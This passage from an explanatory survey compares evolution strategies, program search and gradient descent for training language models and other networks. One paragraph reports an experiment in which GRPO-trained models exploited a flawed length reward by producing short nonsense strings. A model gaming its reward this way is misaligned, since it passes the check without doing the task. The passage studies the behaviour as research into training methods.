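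In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to fine-tune seven language models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, adjusting every parameter. They compared this with two reinforcement learning methods: PPO, an older standard method, and GRPO, which samples several responses to each question and makes the better ones more probable. The task was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3.

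The table shows accuracy for five of the seven models. The GRPO results are for groups of 30 responses.

| Model | Before tuning | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

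Across the seven models, ES raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for GRPO. Every method evaluated the same number of training samples. Qiu and colleagues tried several settings for each reinforcement learning run but used the same setting for every ES run, which should have favoured reinforcement learning.

ES may do well here partly because reinforcement learning doesn't get an exact gradient either. Backpropagation can compute how each parameter affects the probability of a response, but the program still has to estimate the expected score from a sample of responses. Every token involves a random choice, so a long response may involve hundreds of random choices but receive only one score. Qiu and colleagues had each ES copy always pick its most probable token, so all the randomness came from the one draw of noise at the start. They argue that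 this makes it easier to tell which changes helped.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether models trained with each method would exploit a flawed reward. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for giving answers close in length to the shortest correct answer, without checking whether the answers were right. Models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to produce short strings of nonsense symbols, unless the reward included a large enough penalty for departing from the original model. The researchers did not see this with ES, even though it had no such penalty. At a similar reward of about 0.92, the ES model's output probabilities were also about half as far from the original model's as those of the best GRPO model.

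Their explanation is that ES optimizes the average score of many randomly perturbed copies of the model. A trick that works only at very precise parameter values would fail in most of the copies and barely raise the average. This is plausible, but a trick that survived the noise would still raise the average, and the evidence comes from one model and one simple reward, with four runs per setting.

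### How well the advantage holds up

Sarkar and colleagues obtained more mixed results with EGGROLL, a faster form of ES. They fine-tuned RWKV-7, a recurrent language model. On the version with 1.5 billion parameters, EGGROLL reached 35% on Countdown and GRPO reached 23% with the same hardware and time. EGGROLL also did better on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. But when they fine-tuned Qwen models, which are transformers, the two methods performed about equally.

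The architecture probably explains part of this difference. A recurrent model's state stays the same size however much text it produces, so more copies fit in memory than with a transformer. On a single GPU, EGGROLL ran 1,024 generations of the recurrent model in parallel, compared with 64 for GRPO, which also needs memory for backpropagation.

In a comparison published in January 2026, Abdi and colleagues found that ES came within 3 to 4 points of GRPO on their tasks, but that the ES models lost much more of their earlier abilities. Together, these results suggest that ES is competitive with reinforcement learning for fine-tuning, but not that it is generally better. The large margins on Countdown may be specific to that task or to how Qiu and colleagues ran the baselines.

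On the other hand, ES methods are still improving quickly. EGGROLL tests each random direction twice, with opposite signs. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) tests each direction once and compares its score with the average score of the other copies, so it can try twice as many directions with the same computation. In the same training time, this improved GSM8K accuracy over EGGROLL by 2.9 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 14.1 points for 8 billion and 7.9 points for 14 billion.

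ES can also tune a model when reinforcement learning would need too much memory. Sarkar and colleagues used it to train a 14-billion-parameter RWKV-7 model on 32 GPUs for 12 hours. The model's accuracy rose from 7% to 33% on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American maths competition for school students, but only from 11% to 13% on another competition. They could not compare these results with GRPO, because the Adam optimiser's extra memory made GRPO infeasible in this setup.

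### Why so few copies can be enough

With 30 copies and 7 billion parameters, the formula gives a relative error of more than 200 million, so the estimated gradient is almost entirely noise. ES can still work if nearly all of that noise is harmless, as it would be if the "effective dimension" that Gasnikov and colleagues suggested were small.

Suppose the score depends on only 20 directions in the space of parameters. Noise along the other directions doesn't affect the score, so the problem is equivalent to one with 20 parameters. If the noise is drawn from a bell curve, the relative error within those 20 directions is about (20 + 1)/30, or 0.7. The step also includes a large random movement along the other directions, which doesn't change the score.

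A pretrained model might be like this because it already has most of the abilities the task requires. A model that has read a lot of arithmetic may only need to use that knowledge more consistently, and perhaps a few directions control how consistently it does so. Qiu and colleagues also offer this only as a possible explanation. They cite a 2021 study on the low intrinsic dimension of language models but didn't measure how many directions mattered in their own runs.

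If this explanation is right, it also suggests why ES might cause forgetting. Changing the parameters in a direction that doesn't affect the Countdown score may greatly affect translation, and training on that score does nothing to prevent such changes. With the settings from one of the conciseness experiments, a typical parameter would drift by roughly 0.003 over 1,000 rounds if the random movements were independent from one round to the next. That is three times the size of the noise that the program added to each copy.

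The smaller change that Qiu and colleagues measured is consistent with this. They measured it on test prompts from the conciseness task, where the score would have discouraged harmful changes, but forgetting affects abilities outside that task.

Whether ES could train a language model from scratch is a separate question, because the earlier training by gradient descent may be why ES had so few directions to search.

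### A population of a million

Pretraining with ES needs far more copies, and ordinary ES uses GPUs very inefficiently. A GPU is fast when it can use each number it fetches from memory many times. If every copy has its own noise for every weight, the GPU uses each perturbed weight in only one multiplication. Sarkar and colleagues calculate that it then performs less than one operation per byte of memory traffic, while an H100, a common AI chip, needs about 300 to run at full speed.

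EGGROLL reduces this traffic by giving the noise a simple structure. For a layer whose weights form a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, ordinary ES draws about 16.8 million random numbers per copy. EGGROLL in its simplest form draws one number for each row and one for each column, or 8,192, and the noise for a weight is the product of its row's number and its column's number. If two rows have the numbers 1 and −2 and two columns have 3 and 0.5, the noise on the four weights is 3, 0.5, −6 and −1.

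The GPU can then apply the original weights to the inputs of all the copies in one large multiplication and add a small correction for each copy. For large networks and populations, this is over a hundred times faster than ordinary ES and up to 91% as fast as running the model without training it.

Each copy's noise is now very regular, but the sum over many copies can change the weights in any pattern. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that for a grid of this size, the simplified noise increases the variance of the gradient estimate by only 0.098%. With EGGROLL, each copy therefore needs far less computing power, with almost no loss of accuracy, but the number of copies needed doesn't fall.

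Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to pretrain EGG, a small recurrent language model with about 4.9 million parameters, whose weights are all 8-bit integers. EGG lacks the activation functions that normally let a network compute more than a weighted sum, and relies instead on the clipping that happens when a result is too large for an 8-bit number. Ordinary backpropagation can't train such a network directly because an integer can't change by a tiny amount.

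They varied the population from 2 copies to 1,048,576. A population of 2, which is similar to MeZO, did much worse than larger ones. The best result was a loss of 3.40 bits per byte on new text, where a byte is roughly one character. A transformer with the same number of layers and the same width, trained by backpropagation, reached 3.58. On average, these losses correspond to giving the correct byte a probability of about 9.5% and 8.4%.

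### How fair the comparison is

This is an achievement for a method that many researchers thought could not pretrain a language model. But it isn't good evidence that ES can match backpropagation, for several reasons.

The largest population used about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the transformer. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge this, and present the result as a way to use extra computation when data is limited. But a developer could also use that much computation for backpropagation, for example to train a larger model or make more passes over the same data.

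The transformer also used a weak optimiser, plain stochastic gradient descent. Transformers train much better with AdamW or something similar, which is what developers normally use. EGG's own update rule is arguably closer to Adam than to plain gradient descent, because it mainly uses the scores to decide whether each weight should go up or down.

Both models also trained on very small batches. EGG read 16 sequences at a time and updated its weights after every 100 characters, so each update used only about 1,600 characters. The gradient on so little text is a poor estimate of the gradient on the whole dataset. Adding more copies can't fix this, because it only improves the estimate of the gradient on the same 1,600 characters, which backpropagation already computes exactly. EGG's advantage must therefore come from something else, such as its architecture, its update rule or the smoothing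 effect of the noise. A fairer test would train the same kind of recurrent network by both methods.

Both losses are poor in absolute terms. In the compression tests by Delétang and colleagues, gzip reduced Wikipedia text to 32.3% of its size, or about 2.6 bits per byte. EGG was trained on different text, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a language model at 3.40 bits per byte has learned only the most basic patterns of spelling and vocabulary.

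The number of copies needed may also make the method hard to scale. The best run used about one copy for every five parameters. At the same ratio, Llama 3.1 405B would need nearly 90 billion copies for every update. Larger networks might need proportionally fewer copies, but the experiment can't show whether they would, because EGG was a single small model.

### A direct comparison with backpropagation

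Chaubard and colleagues come closer to a fair test. Their method, SOMA, reduces the noise by splitting the model into smaller networks, called experts. A program sorts the training text into clusters by topic, and each expert trains on one cluster. Each expert also has its own loss, so noise in one expert's parameters doesn't disturb the estimates for another. To make a prediction, the system averages the probabilities from up to four experts.

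SOMA uses zeroth-order training, by random perturbation, only for the recurrent body of each expert. It trains the output layer with exact gradients, which can be computed without a backward pass through the rest of the network.

The table compares models with about 8.4 million parameters after roughly 150 GPU-hours of training. The losses are per byte and use natural logarithms, so EGG's 3.40 bits is equivalent to a loss of 2.36.

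| Method | Random directions per update | Updates | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOMA with two experts | 64 | 65,000 | 1.76 |
| Single network | 64 | 30,000 | 2.00 |
| Single network | 256 | 1,320 | 2.11 |
| Single network | 1,024 | 839 | 2.00 |
| EGGROLL | – | 7,400 | 2.21 |

Using more directions per update didn't help the single network, because it could then make far fewer updates. This fits the earlier calculation that a few accurate steps and many inaccurate ones make similar progress for the same number of runs. The EGGROLL result comes from a reproduction by Chaubard and colleagues, so EGGROLL's inventors might have done better with different settings.

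An appendix to the paper compares the same kinds of network trained by backpropagation, at about 100 GPU-hours. It reports losses on a different set of test documents.

| Model | Random perturbation | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 2.03 | 1.01 |
| Two experts | 1.83 | 1.05 |
| Eight experts | 2.02 | 1.18 |

The best perturbation result is far behind backpropagation. A loss of 1.83 corresponds to a typical probability of 16% for the correct byte, and 1.05 corresponds to 35%. More training leaves most of the gap. Chaubard and colleagues trained a version with 256 experts for 41,900 GPU-hours, and its loss on the same documents was 1.71. A single network trained by backpropagation reached 1.02 after 50 GPU-hours.

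The hardware and some training settings differed between the methods, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Chaubard and colleagues conclude that their training recipes show no advantage over backpropagation on this task.

The table also shows that the best architecture depends on the training method. Splitting the network into two experts helped random perturbation because each estimate covered fewer parameters and was therefore less noisy. The same split made the model slightly worse with backpropagation, which doesn't have this noise, because the experts could no longer learn from each other's text. Less noise didn't always improve predictions, however. With 256 experts, the relative variance was 118 times lower than for a single network, but a model with two experts reached a lower loss for the same amount of training because each expert was larger.

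Random perturbation can therefore pretrain a small language model, but very inefficiently. These networks are nearly 50,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, and in theory the disadvantage grows with size unless large networks have some helpful structure that these small ones lack.

### Whether it is still gradient descent

Sarkar and colleagues prove that the average ES update approaches the gradient as the number of parameters grows, provided the noise is small enough. If the noise on each parameter has typical size σ and the network has d parameters, the total length of the noise is about σ√d. The theorem requires σ to shrink faster than 1/√d, so that this length goes to zero. It also assumes that the score is smooth near the current parameters, although it may have jumps further away.

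Any smooth function is almost straight over a short enough distance, so with small noise, evolution strategies (ES) measures the slope almost correctly on average. With larger noise, the function's curvature biases the estimate. For example, if the score is x³ and x is 1, the true slope is 3, but the average ES estimate is 3 + 3σ², where σ is the size of the noise. That is 3.03 when σ is 0.1 and 6 when σ is 1. In a network with d parameters, such errors can add up to something proportional to σ²d, so the noise per parameter has to be smaller in a larger network.

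EGGROLL has the same limit under somewhat stricter assumptions. However, Kaya and Hashemi show that at a fixed noise level its average update is not always the gradient of a function. They construct an example in which the update pushes the parameters away from a point that is clearly a local maximum of the score. This problem disappears for quadratic functions. In their language model runs, correcting it wasn't worth the extra computation, so the effect is probably small in practice.

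The theorem covers only the average over infinitely many copies. The number of copies a program needs to get close to that average still depends on the variance formula. When the noise is small and the loss is smooth, as in ordinary pretraining, ES is therefore a compute-intensive way of doing gradient descent.

ES is a more serious alternative when the slopes of the loss don't exist or aren't useful. EGG is one example, and Sarkar and colleagues also suggest using ES to train systems that combine a neural network with a calculator or other conventional program in the middle. Fine-tuning on right-or-wrong answers is a less clear case, since reinforcement learning can also handle such scores. But reinforcement learning also has to estimate its gradient from samples, so ES is at much less of a disadvantage there than in pretraining.

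Even in these cases, ES improves the network by small steps up an estimated slope of the average score over many noisy copies, though it needs neither backpropagation nor a network with usable slopes. A genetic algorithm departs further from gradient descent, because it keeps the best copies and mutates them again without averaging. According to Qiu and colleagues, such algorithms have given encouraging results on networks with up to about four million parameters. But when researchers used one in 2024 to fine-tune about 9.5 million parameters of a transformer, it did worse than Adam.

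## Whether program search can do without gradients

Evolution strategies and gradient descent both adjust numbers. Program synthesis instead searches for a computer program that does what the training examples require. A program's instructions have no gradient because a search can't move from one instruction to another in small steps. For example, there is nothing halfway between an instruction that adds 1 to a number and one that doubles it.

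### Why the search explodes

The simplest method is to try every program. A language with 20 instructions has 20 programs of length one, 400 of length two, and 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, of length 10. Doubling the length squares the number of programs, so there are about 10²⁶ of length 20.

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) used a search of this kind as a baseline for its own system, testing up to 400 million programs per task in 24 hours. At that rate, trying every program of length 10 would take 70 years, and trying every program of length 20 would take about 700 trillion years.

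The search would be much easier if the score showed how many of the 10 instructions were correct. It could then fix one position at a time and would need at most 20 × 10 = 200 tests. Real scores rarely show this, because one wrong instruction can make the whole output wrong. Evolutionary search, which keeps the better programs and changes them slightly, works only if partly correct programs tend to score better than useless ones.

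### Learned libraries

DreamCoder shortens the programs it has to find. After solving some tasks, it looks for fragments that several solutions share and adds them to its language as new instructions. It also trains a neural network to predict which instructions a new task is likely to need.

Suppose five new instructions are added to the language, each equivalent to a sequence of four old ones, so that a program of length 20 becomes one of length 5. The language now has 25 instructions, but the search is far smaller. If the network also narrows each choice to five plausible instructions, the search becomes trivial, with only 3,125 possible programs of that length.

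| Search | Choices per step | Steps | Programs | Time at 400 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original language | 20 | 20 | 10²⁶ | 700 trillion years |
| With the library | 25 | 5 | 9.8 million | 35 minutes |
| With the library and the network | 5 | 5 | 3,125 | Under a second |

In one experiment, DreamCoder learned to filter a list, then used that to find the largest number, used that to find the nth largest, and used that to sort. Its sorting program had five function calls, and the search took less than 10 minutes. Written in the original language, without the learned functions, the same program has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute force would need more than 10⁷² years to find it. On 108 text-editing problems, learning raised the share that DreamCoder solved within 10 minutes from 3.7% to 79.6%.

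DreamCoder's performance depended partly on its neural network, which was trained with gradients. In tests on drawing pictures and building towers of blocks, the full system solved nearly all the new tasks, but no version without the network or without library learning solved more than 60%. DreamCoder also used gradient descent to set the numbers in its formulas when fitting curves.

### Language models that propose programs

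A language model trained on human code has already learned many useful fragments and which changes are plausible. Google DeepMind used this learning in FunSearch (2023), which had a language model write new versions of a short function and kept the ones that scored well. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extended the method from 10 or 20 lines of code to hundreds. FunSearch needed millions of samples from its model, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands.

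A user gives AlphaEvolve a starting program and an evaluator, code that scores any candidate program. The system puts some earlier programs and their scores into a prompt, and one of Google's Gemini models proposes an edit. The evaluator runs the edited program, and the system stores the result for later prompts. This loop computes no gradients, and the evaluator filters out the model's bad suggestions.

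AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a faster way to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The ordinary method takes 8 multiplications for two 2 × 2 matrices and 64 for two 4 × 4 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do the 2 × 2 case with 7, as Google DeepMind (2022) explains, and applying his method twice does the 4 × 4 case with 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 for 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers.

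The reduction grows with matrix size, because the method also works when each entry is a block of numbers. Multiplying two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices this way takes five levels of blocks and about 255 million multiplications, 10% fewer than with the 49-multiplication method. DeepMind's wording of the claim was partly confusing, according to *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on the mathematics forum MaplePrimes. A method from 1968 also needs only 48 multiplications for ordinary numbers, but it doesn't work on blocks, because it requires a × b to equal b × a.

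Gradients also played a part in the discovery. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), AlphaEvolve evolved a gradient-based optimiser for this problem, and that optimiser then found the multiplication method. AlphaEvolve's search made 15 successive changes to the optimiser, including to its loss function and the way it set its starting values.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Google DeepMind reports that most of these experiments took only hours to set up, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use the system, describes many months of work to find the constraints and scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Some of the intelligence in the results may therefore come from the people who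 design the score. AlphaEvolve also needs an automatic evaluator, so it can't be used on problems where someone has to do an experiment by hand.

### Later versions of the loop

Other developers have copied the loop successfully. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. Developers often report results on different problems, so it is hard to say which successor was the strongest in 2026.

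Cognizant's *How a Self-Improving AI Agent Broke a Decade-Old Math Record* (2026) reports a result that anyone can check. The company's agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, repeatedly rewrote its own program for fitting 27 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. It reached 2.685979, beating the 2011 record of 2.685350. The improvement is only 0.023%, but the arrangement was new, so the agent can't have copied it from its training data.

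AlphaEvolve has also raised the lower bounds on five Ramsey numbers by one each, according to Báo Gia Lai's *AlphaEvolve của Google DeepMind vừa phá 5 kỷ lục về số Ramsey*, a Vietnamese news report. One of them is R(3,13), the smallest number of guests that guarantees either 3 who all know each other or 13 who are all strangers, whose lower bound rose from 60 to 61. DeepMind has since moved towards teams of agents. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) combines such teams with formal verification, which checks a result by mathematical proof, to improve quantum algorithms for chemistry and fusion research.

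### AXIOM, a learner without gradients

AXIOM, a system from the company Verses AI, is designed to learn simple video games from screen pixels without using gradients or neural networks (Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, *AXIOM*, 2025). It divides each frame into objects, sorts the objects into types, and keeps a list of simple motions such as falling and bouncing. It also learns what makes an object switch from one motion to another and what brings a reward. It chooses an action by using this model to simulate several possible futures.

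Each part of the model is a set of clusters. When AXIOM observes something new, it finds the cluster that fits it best, or creates a new one if none fits well enough. It then updates the cluster with a formula. In a simplified case, if four objects have an average width of 10 and a fifth has a width of 15, AXIOM calculates the new average, 11, without using a gradient or a step size. Every 500 frames, it tries to merge clusters. Merging can turn several separate misses at the bottom of the screen into a general rule that missing the ball loses points.

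Heins and colleagues compared AXIOM with BBF and DreamerV3, two gradient-trained systems known for learning from little experience. Each system played ten games for 10,000 steps per game. The table shows total reward for six of the games, averaged over ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 |
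| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |

AXIOM had the highest average in six of the ten games and tied for the highest in two. In the other two, Drive and Cross, its average was below those of both rivals, although the results on Cross varied a lot between runs. Heins and colleagues nevertheless write that AXIOM was better than or on par with both rivals in every game.

AXIOM is also small, with at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating its model takes 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF. But planning brings AXIOM's total to between 270 and 552 milliseconds per step, so although it needs less experience than BBF, it takes more computing time per step.

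These results show that a system can learn a useful model of a simple world without gradients. They are weaker evidence about harder worlds, because Heins and colleagues designed the games themselves, with single-coloured shapes that move smoothly and seldom interact. AXIOM's built-in assumptions fit such games very well, while the gradient-trained systems had to learn the same facts from pixels. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered these assumptions by hand, and they leave Atari games and Minecraft to future work.

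### Chollet's case for combining the two

François Chollet, an AI researcher, is the best-known advocate of program synthesis. In 2019 he introduced ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. According to Turing Post, he argued that deep learning was limited in reasoning and generalisation, and that writing a small program for each new task could be a key step towards intelligent machines.

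The argument is strongest when there are few examples. Many settings of a large network would fit three pairs of grids and give different answers on a fourth. A short program that reproduces all three pairs is much less likely to do so by chance, and it applies its rule exactly to any new grid. Such a program is hard to find, so Chollet wants neural networks to suggest which programs to try, and a discrete search to combine and check them. He and Mike Knoop set out this plan in 2024 in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, which opens by claiming that "Deep learning is not enough to beat ARC Prize", their competition on these puzzles.

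A later experiment gives some reason to doubt Chollet's plan, though one failure doesn't refute it. Researchers at Cognizant tried to train a network to guide an evolutionary search on ARC, but this worked less well than they had hoped. The small transformer they had built to generate candidates was more useful, and solved about 76% of the public puzzles in the first version of ARC, according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026). This shows that a gradient-trained network can solve most of these puzzles without writing an explicit program, although the transformer's designers had adapted it closely to them.

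Chollet founded a laboratory called Ndea in 2025 to pursue his approach. The lab doesn't appear to have published results yet, so the evidence for guided program synthesis still comes from other groups.

The search itself can also use gradients. Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) represent programs in a form that a neural network can execute. Their system guesses a program and then improves the guess by gradient descent through that network. They report that it beats several other methods on tasks that require combining familiar pieces in new ways. Whether a gradient is available therefore depends on how the designer represents the program.

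### What would count as free of gradients

AlphaEvolve's outer search uses no gradients, but it relies on Gemini models, trained by gradient descent, to propose edits. Random changes to hundreds of lines of code would nearly always break the program. Novikov and colleagues found that the system did better as the language model improved. AlphaEvolve is therefore weak evidence that AI can do without gradient descent, though it is good evidence that search can improve on a model's first suggestions.

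The finished program may not need a neural network. AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule for Google's data centres that is ordinary readable code and, according to Google DeepMind, recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. *ReaComp* (Naik, 2026) turned the written reasoning of language models into reusable solvers that can handle many tasks by themselves. These programs run without gradients, but finding them depended on models trained by gradient descent.

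A fully gradient-free system must learn without gradients and use no gradient-trained network to propose or score candidates. AXIOM and AlexNot both meet this standard. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot as an evolutionary search for short programs, guided by hand-written pattern matchers. AlexNot would fail a stricter standard that also excluded help from gradient-trained systems during development, because Claude assisted with the code.

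Case and Danger report that AlexNot solves 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC's harder second version, using about 30 seconds of processor time for each. Cognizant's small transformer solved about 17% of that version's puzzles. Case and Danger compare AlexNot's score with those of the best entries in the 2025 competition, but those entries faced a private set of puzzles. The third-place entry scored 12.6%, according to ARC Prize. Case and Danger got a better result, 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, by combining AlexNot with the neural network that won in 2025, and they don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

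The best gradient-free learners described here have managed only simple games and a minority of small grid puzzles, and both rely on knowledge that people built in. Programs without gradients can do much more when people supply enough of the knowledge. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 with a huge search and largely hand-written rules for judging positions. But the best chess program today, Stockfish, pairs its search with a neural network, as Scientific American notes.

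## Whether generalisation comes from the optimiser or the architecture

A replacement for gradient descent would have to produce networks that fit the training data and also generalise, which means doing well on cases outside that data. Researchers disagree about how much generalisation comes from gradient descent and how much from the architecture. If it comes mainly from gradient descent, another optimiser could reach an equally low training loss and still produce a network that does poorly on new cases.

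### Many ways to fit the same data

The small model from the first section, w·x + b, had two training examples, with right answers of 3 when x is 1 and 5 when x is 2. Suppose a third parameter, c, changes the rule to

w·x + b + c·(x − 1)·(x − 2)

The new term is zero at both examples, so with w = 2 and b = 1 the model fits them perfectly whatever c is. But at x = 3 it predicts 7 + 2c, which is 7 when c is 0 and 27 when c is 10. If the true pattern is a straight line, nearly all of these perfect fits are wrong.

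A network with more parameters than training examples has far more freedom of this kind. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) cites a 2017 experiment in which image networks memorised randomly assigned labels, which contain nothing that applies to new images. Such networks generalise well when trained on real labels, so something must favour the solutions that generalise.

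Many researchers credit gradient descent for generalisation. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys work on its implicit bias, which is its tendency to find some of the solutions that fit the data rather than others. In the example, the slope for c is the average of 2 × error × (x − 1)(x − 2), which is always zero, so gradient descent never changes c. Training finds the straight line if c starts at 0, but if c starts at 4, the trained model predicts 15 at x = 3. The tendency therefore comes from gradient descent and the starting values together.

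The rival explanation, the volume hypothesis, is that solutions that generalise take up most of the space of parameter settings that fit the data, so even random guessing would usually find a good one.

Whether this is true depends on how the architecture uses its parameters. If c is a single number drawn at random between −1 and 1, it is typically about 0.5 in size, and the prediction at x = 3 is off by about 1. If the architecture instead computes c by multiplying five parameters, each drawn from that same range, c can still take any value between −1 and 1, but about half the time it is smaller than 0.01 in size, which puts the prediction within 0.02 of the right answer. This architecture has a simplicity bias, meaning that most of its parameter settings produce something very close to a straight line.

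### Guess and check

*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2022) proposed the volume hypothesis and tested it with a deliberately crude method called guess and check. A program draws every parameter at random and runs the network on the training examples. If the network gets them all right, the program keeps it. Otherwise, it draws every parameter again. Failed guesses don't influence later ones, so the method adds no bias of its own among the networks that fit.

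The experiments used a version of LeNet, an early image network, with over 10,000 parameters. The network had to tell apart two categories from MNIST or CIFAR-10, given between 2 and 32 training images. Bad solutions existed, because the same network could get every training image right and all 10,000 test images wrong. Yet among networks with a similar training loss, those found by guessing did about as well on new images as those trained by stochastic gradient descent.

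The restriction to a similar loss matters because two networks can both classify every training image correctly and still have different losses, if one is more confident. In slides about the work, Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent would do "much much better" without this restriction, since most guessed networks have a fairly high loss. Their comparison therefore leaves out one of the main advantages of gradient descent, its ability to reach lower losses.

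Chiang and colleagues also tried two other gradient-free methods on sets of 100 to 1,000 images in ten categories. One changes a single parameter at a time, and the other searches at random near the best solution so far. Both generalised about as well as gradient descent. These methods improve step by step, so the results don't directly support the volume hypothesis, a limitation acknowledged in the slides. But the results are evidence that a network can generalise without gradients, at least on small problems.

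### Finding a fit and generalising from it

Guess and check is limited to tiny training sets because the number of attempts needed rises very quickly as the set grows. With two categories, labelling 32 images by coin flip gets every label right about once in 4 billion attempts.

The number of guesses and the number of training examples needed are very different quantities. Suppose a single guess has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of producing a network that computes the right function. The program then needs about 2¹⁰⁰ guesses, or roughly 10³⁰, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion guesses per second.

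But the network that finally passed would probably be good, even with a modest training set. A network that is wrong on at least 10% of cases gets a random training example right with a probability of at most 0.9, so it gets all 702 examples right with a probability of at most 0.9⁷⁰², or about 10⁻³². That is about a hundredth of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the chance that the program accepts such a network is below 1%.

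If the probability of a right guess were 2⁻²⁰⁰, the program would need about 10⁶⁰ guesses but only about 1,360 examples. As Pakman and colleagues explain, the number of guesses grows as 1/p, where p is the probability of a right guess, while the number of examples grows only with −log p. Solomonoff induction is similar, since the bound on its extra loss grows only with the length of the program that generates the data.

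So even if the volume hypothesis is true, developers still need an efficient optimiser, but they could choose one for its speed without worrying much about which of the many fits it finds.

### A better start for gradient descent

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in the original comparison. Chiang and colleagues had started gradient descent from weights drawn between −1 and 1, an unusually large range for this network. Large weights produce large scores. For two categories, the loss on an example is ln(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the right category's score minus the wrong one's. The magnitude of the loss's slope is 0.27 when g is 1 but only 0.00005 when g is 10. Gradient descent therefore almost stopped as soon as the network classified the training images correctly.

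Peleg and Hein repeated the test with 2,000 networks for each method, using 16 pictures of the digits 0 and 7. Guessing averaged 82.8% accuracy on new pictures. Gradient descent averaged 83.6% from the original starting weights and 96.3% from the standard, smaller ones. Using the smaller weights made no difference to guessing, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same number doesn't change which category has the higher score.

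They also started gradient descent from 500 guessed networks that already had perfect training scores. Further training raised their average test accuracy from 82.5% to 95%. This is strong evidence that gradient descent has a helpful bias, since the improvement can't be explained by a change in the architecture, the training images or the training score.

But the architecture contributes something too, because 82.8% is far above the 50% expected from guessing. Some of that margin may just reflect how different a 0 looks from a 7.

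Peleg and Hein then varied the network's width and depth. Adding more units to each layer improved the results of gradient descent but made little difference to guessing. Adding layers made guessing worse, while gradient descent either got worse or stayed the same. Their LeNet networks for MNIST had between 198 and 43,746 parameters. Nearly all the tests used at most 32 training images, although a check with 128 images showed the same trends.

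### What networks compute before training

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, looked for the architecture's bias directly by studying untrained networks with random weights. They gave each network a grid of points and drew its outputs as a greyscale picture, which is smooth if the network computes a simple function and looks like noise if the function is complex. They measured complexity in several ways, including how well the outputs could be compressed.

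Networks built with ReLU, a common component that replaces negative numbers with zero, almost always computed simple functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. With some other components, such as sine waves, the functions became much more complex as depth or weight size increased. Two other standard parts of modern networks also favoured simple functions: residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network. Simplicity bias is therefore a property of particular designs, not of neural networks in general.

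To test how much this matters, Teney and colleagues designed a network with no preference for simple functions. Gradient descent could train it, but they call it "practically useless" because it lacks that preference. They also found that Chiang and colleagues' result held when they changed the loss function, but not when they used this architecture. Any bias gradient descent has was not enough to make up for the network's design.

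A bias towards simple functions only helps when the right answer is simple. In one task, a network had to add several whole numbers, find the remainder after dividing by 10, 7 or 4, and decide whether that remainder was in the lower half of its range. Dividing by a smaller number makes the answer switch more often as the sum increases. ReLU networks learned the version with 10. With 7 and 4, they could fit the training data perfectly but failed on new cases, while some networks with a bias towards more complex functions succeeded.

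Most of these networks were small, but Teney and colleagues also generated 1,000 sequences from untrained copies of GPT-2, each with new random weights. The sequences were fairly repetitive, although random weights could have produced random text. This suggests transformers have some simplicity bias too, but it doesn't show how much that bias affects a trained language model. Teney and colleagues say their results don't rule out a separate bias from gradient descent.

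### What mathematicians have proved

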